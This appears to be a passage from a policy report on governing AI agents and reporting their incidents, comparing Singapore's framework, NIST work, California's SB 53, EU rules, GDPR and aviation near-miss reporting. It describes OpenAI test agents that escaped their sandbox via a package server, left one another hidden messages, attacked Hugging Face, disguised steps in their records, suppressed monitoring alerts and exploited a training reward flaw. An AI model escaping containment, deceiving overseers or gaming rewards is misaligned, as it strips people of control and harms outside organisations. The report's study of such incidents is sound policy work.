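IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and revised it in May. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* describes four steps: assess the risks and limit agents' powers, keep people accountable, apply technical controls throughout an agent's life, and train its users. Under the January version, each agent should have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a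 person or a department. This is looser than the proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who want a named person. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), the revision drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added guidance on managing agents' identities and on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

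NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In its February concept paper, NIST asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. NIST's cybersecurity centre has published a summary of the comments, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still describes a draft project plan as a future step. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) Companies needn't wait for the result, since NIST advises starting with existing identity standards.

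### How good is the evidence?

Technical limits that block a particular action have the best evidence behind them. For example, Okta's list of permitted addresses stopped somebody from using a stolen Drift token. At OpenAI, three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt package server failed on 6 July. But agents got out by another route about 35 hours later, so the repair fixed one weakness but did not contain the agents.

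Written instructions are less reliable. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which agents summarising meetings leaked private information at a rate of about 40 per cent, despite explicit instructions in their prompts to protect it. The UK AI Security Institute's quick response is some evidence that monitoring helps, though that response came only after days of activity.

The case for registers, expiry dates and stop drills rests mostly on experience with staff accounts and older software. That case is strong because an agent's key works much like any other key, but it doesn't show how much these measures reduce harm from agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that gaps in current tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

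A company can get some evidence of whether its register is working by repeating its estimate of unseen agents after a year. A fall from 120 to 40 could mean that the register is working, or that strict rules have driven staff to use free accounts and their own logins, so that those agents no longer appear on either list. The company would need to ask a sample of staff again to find out which had happened.

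## Who has to be told when control is lost?

In July 2026 OpenAI reported the flaw in its package server to JFrog, which makes the software. Software makers have long had channels for such reports, which let them repair a flaw for all their customers. No equally established channel existed for reporting that supposedly isolated agents had been leaving one another messages, even though other laboratories were running similar tests. Other organisations can learn from a precursor of a larger accident only if somebody records it and passes it on.

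### Thresholds and deadlines

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of advanced AI to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

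The EU's AI Act has separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for developers of those models.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
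| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
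| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how personal data is used | Loss, destruction, alteration or exposure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |

The duty to report incidents with general-purpose models began in August 2025. The equivalent duty for high-risk systems was due to start a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

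### An orphaned agent found in time

If the wholesaler's administrator finds the invoice agent before it has paid a false bill or leaked anything, none of these rules requires the wholesaler to tell anyone. The wholesaler hasn't trained an advanced model, matching invoices isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the agent hasn't lost or exposed personal data. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines near misses, but reporting them is voluntary.

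### An agent that deletes a customer's data

European data protection law counts the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach, even if nobody stole it. A company whose agent deletes customer records therefore has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the deletion is unlikely to put the customers at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the customers. A supplier that holds the data on the company's behalf must tell the company without undue delay.

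If the company quickly restores the records from a backup, it may not need to report the breach, but it must still keep its own record of what happened. Of all these rules, this requirement comes closest to a compulsory log of near misses, but it covers only personal data, and nobody routinely compares one company's log with another's. The law also doesn't require the company to state whether an AI agent caused the breach.

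American breach laws mostly concern people who obtain data without permission. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days when somebody acquires certain kinds of personal information. An agent that only deleted the information probably wouldn't trigger that duty.

### A laboratory's agents that break into another company

The attack on Hugging Face looks like exactly what SB 53 was meant to cover, but the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four definitions require actual harm:

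- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. An autonomous cyberattack can qualify, but the risk has to be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.

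The fourth applies, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to elicit it does not count.

Jonathan Snow, a state emergency-services official, said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached the same conclusion. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the laws in California, New York or Illinois.

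The fourth definition is the hardest to rule out. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised steps in their records during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the disguises were small and obvious, so they may not show a higher catastrophic risk. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, when much less was known about what the agents had done.

The European code seems a better fit because it explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches. How the code applies to the unreleased research model that did most of the work is less clear. Data protection law would put the main duty to report on Hugging Face, whose data the agents reached, rather than on OpenAI.

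SB 53's deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may not have to report an incident for weeks, or at all.

### Near misses at companies that only use agents

Wholesalers, hospitals and banks are mostly outside the AI-specific rules because they don't train advanced models. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a hospital that uses one would have to tell the system's provider about a serious incident, but only if harm has already happened. If a forged £40 bill gets past both of the wholesaler's checks, the wholesaler has no duty to share that information, even though it would be useful to every company with similar checks.

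Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents more broadly, as events that "did or could have caused harm". That definition would include the forged bill, but also a huge number of trivial mistakes, since almost any agent error could cause harm in some circumstances. A workable rule for companies that use agents would need a narrower trigger, such as the complete failure of a safeguard.

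*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 as a first step towards better evidence on AI risks. It concludes that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen the law.

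### What becomes public without a legal duty

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents comes from voluntary disclosures, which are hard to compare. IST found the UK AI Security Institute's report the most comprehensive and asked what a standard disclosure form should contain. Even basic details can change when others repeat them. IST and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* both give Hugging Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions, but IST says they took place over four and a half days and The Decoder says two and a half.

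The OECD's incident monitor collects news articles and uses AI to summarise and classify them. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* classes the attack as an incident with realised harm. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* covers overlapping events but classes them as a hazard, with no sign of realised harm. Its summary mentions breaches at Hugging Face and another company, Modal, but also states that no agents left OpenAI's network. A third entry, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), overlaps with both.

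Anyone counting these entries could count the same attack three times. The monitor is useful for finding press coverage, but it can't include a failure that no journalist has heard of, so it misses nearly every failure at companies like the wholesaler.

METR has proposed more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder, AI companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review root-cause investigations of the worst ones. METR's *Updates* lists the proposal under 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, though it is sometimes dated to August. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

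Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

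METR's investigation in August was much smaller and kept to limits agreed with OpenAI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared this to a manufacturer limiting the investigation of an air crash, which he said would make the public furious. Fortune (2026), which reports his remark, calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further, proposing that a government agency investigate the causes of an incident and then require all relevant AI providers, not only the one where the incident happened, to improve their security.

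### How aviation collects near misses

In the United States, accident investigators can demand evidence after a crash, but aviation also has a separate system for reporting mistakes and close calls. NASA has run this confidentialService since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports. NASA removes their names, publishes the reports in a database and sends out alerts about hazards.

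NASA can't punish anyone, and the FAA doesn't use the reports as evidence against the people who send them. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

No equivalent neutral body receives reports of AI incidents. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but the Office of Emergency Services can pass them to other agencies, and developers get no immunity in return for reporting. From 2027 the office must produce an annual anonymised summary for the legislature and governor. That may help lawmakers, but it is too slow to warn another laboratory about a method its agents might soon try.

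Aviation's system also accepts reports from individuals, whether or not their employer agrees. The team at OpenAI that noticed the message board in May could have used a similar system even if its concerns never reached the company's leaders. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but mainly those whose job involves managing critical safety risks. They also need reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that the developer has broken the law. An employee who had seen only odd messages on a package server probably wouldn't have met that test.

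Some of aviation's advantages would be harder to copy. Pilots know when two aircraft have come closer than the rules allow, whereas companies don't yet agree on what counts as an agent incident. Airliners carry flight recorders, but agents' records may be incomplete or open to tampering. AI Investigations' unsigned guide, *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, warns that the evidence investigators need is often held by one company or was never captured. Pilots also have a personal reason to want hazards fixed, since they are on the aircraft.

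### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights the community shares. California could therefore sue even though a state official had said that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack.

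Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment, failed to follow its own policies, and misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. The earlier warnings may help to show that the attack was foreseeable and that the company's assurances were misleading when it made them. OpenAI may struggle to argue that its leaders didn't know about the message board, because courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to the company.

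The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI found out that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own responders found the Hugging Face credentials and then contacted Hugging Face.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic has had similar incidents, which supports OpenAI's first point but doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI had earlier warnings.

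The state wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. A court might instead count every customer who saw a misleading statement, giving a far higher figure. In either case, the court order could matter more than the penalties because it could change how OpenAI runs its tests.

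### Does liability discourage candour?

The case against liability is that companies will reveal less if their disclosures can be used against them. Bonta's complaint supports this worry because, Boone reports, it cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as later OpenAI research on how hard capable models are to supervise. A lawyer at another laboratory might reasonably advise publishing less.

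But voluntary disclosure was already selective. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that it had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly. The other 53 or more may have been minor, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how it defined an incident. The public learned about them only because the state investigated. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, which may mean that legal pressure makes companies more guarded.

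The timing of OpenAI's technical report is some evidence against a strong chilling effect on disclosure. Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena earlier the same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI still published damaging details, including a case in which training rewarded an agent for exploiting a flaw and copying the answer. However, the company may have expected those details to come out anyway, and California hadn't yet sued.

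Liability could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since they can't disclose what they haven't found. California's complaint reduces the incentive not to look by treating missed warnings as a failure too. The wholesaler faces much less of this pressure because outsiders are unlikely to learn that its invoice agent existed.

The example of aviation suggests that governments can encourage candour and still hold companies liable. They could require confidential reports of serious near misses and protect companies that report promptly and honestly, while keeping penalties for concealment and for ignoring known dangers. Under such rules, OpenAI could have reported the message board in May without fear of a penalty, but could still have faced a claim for restarting its tests in July despite the takeover of its server.
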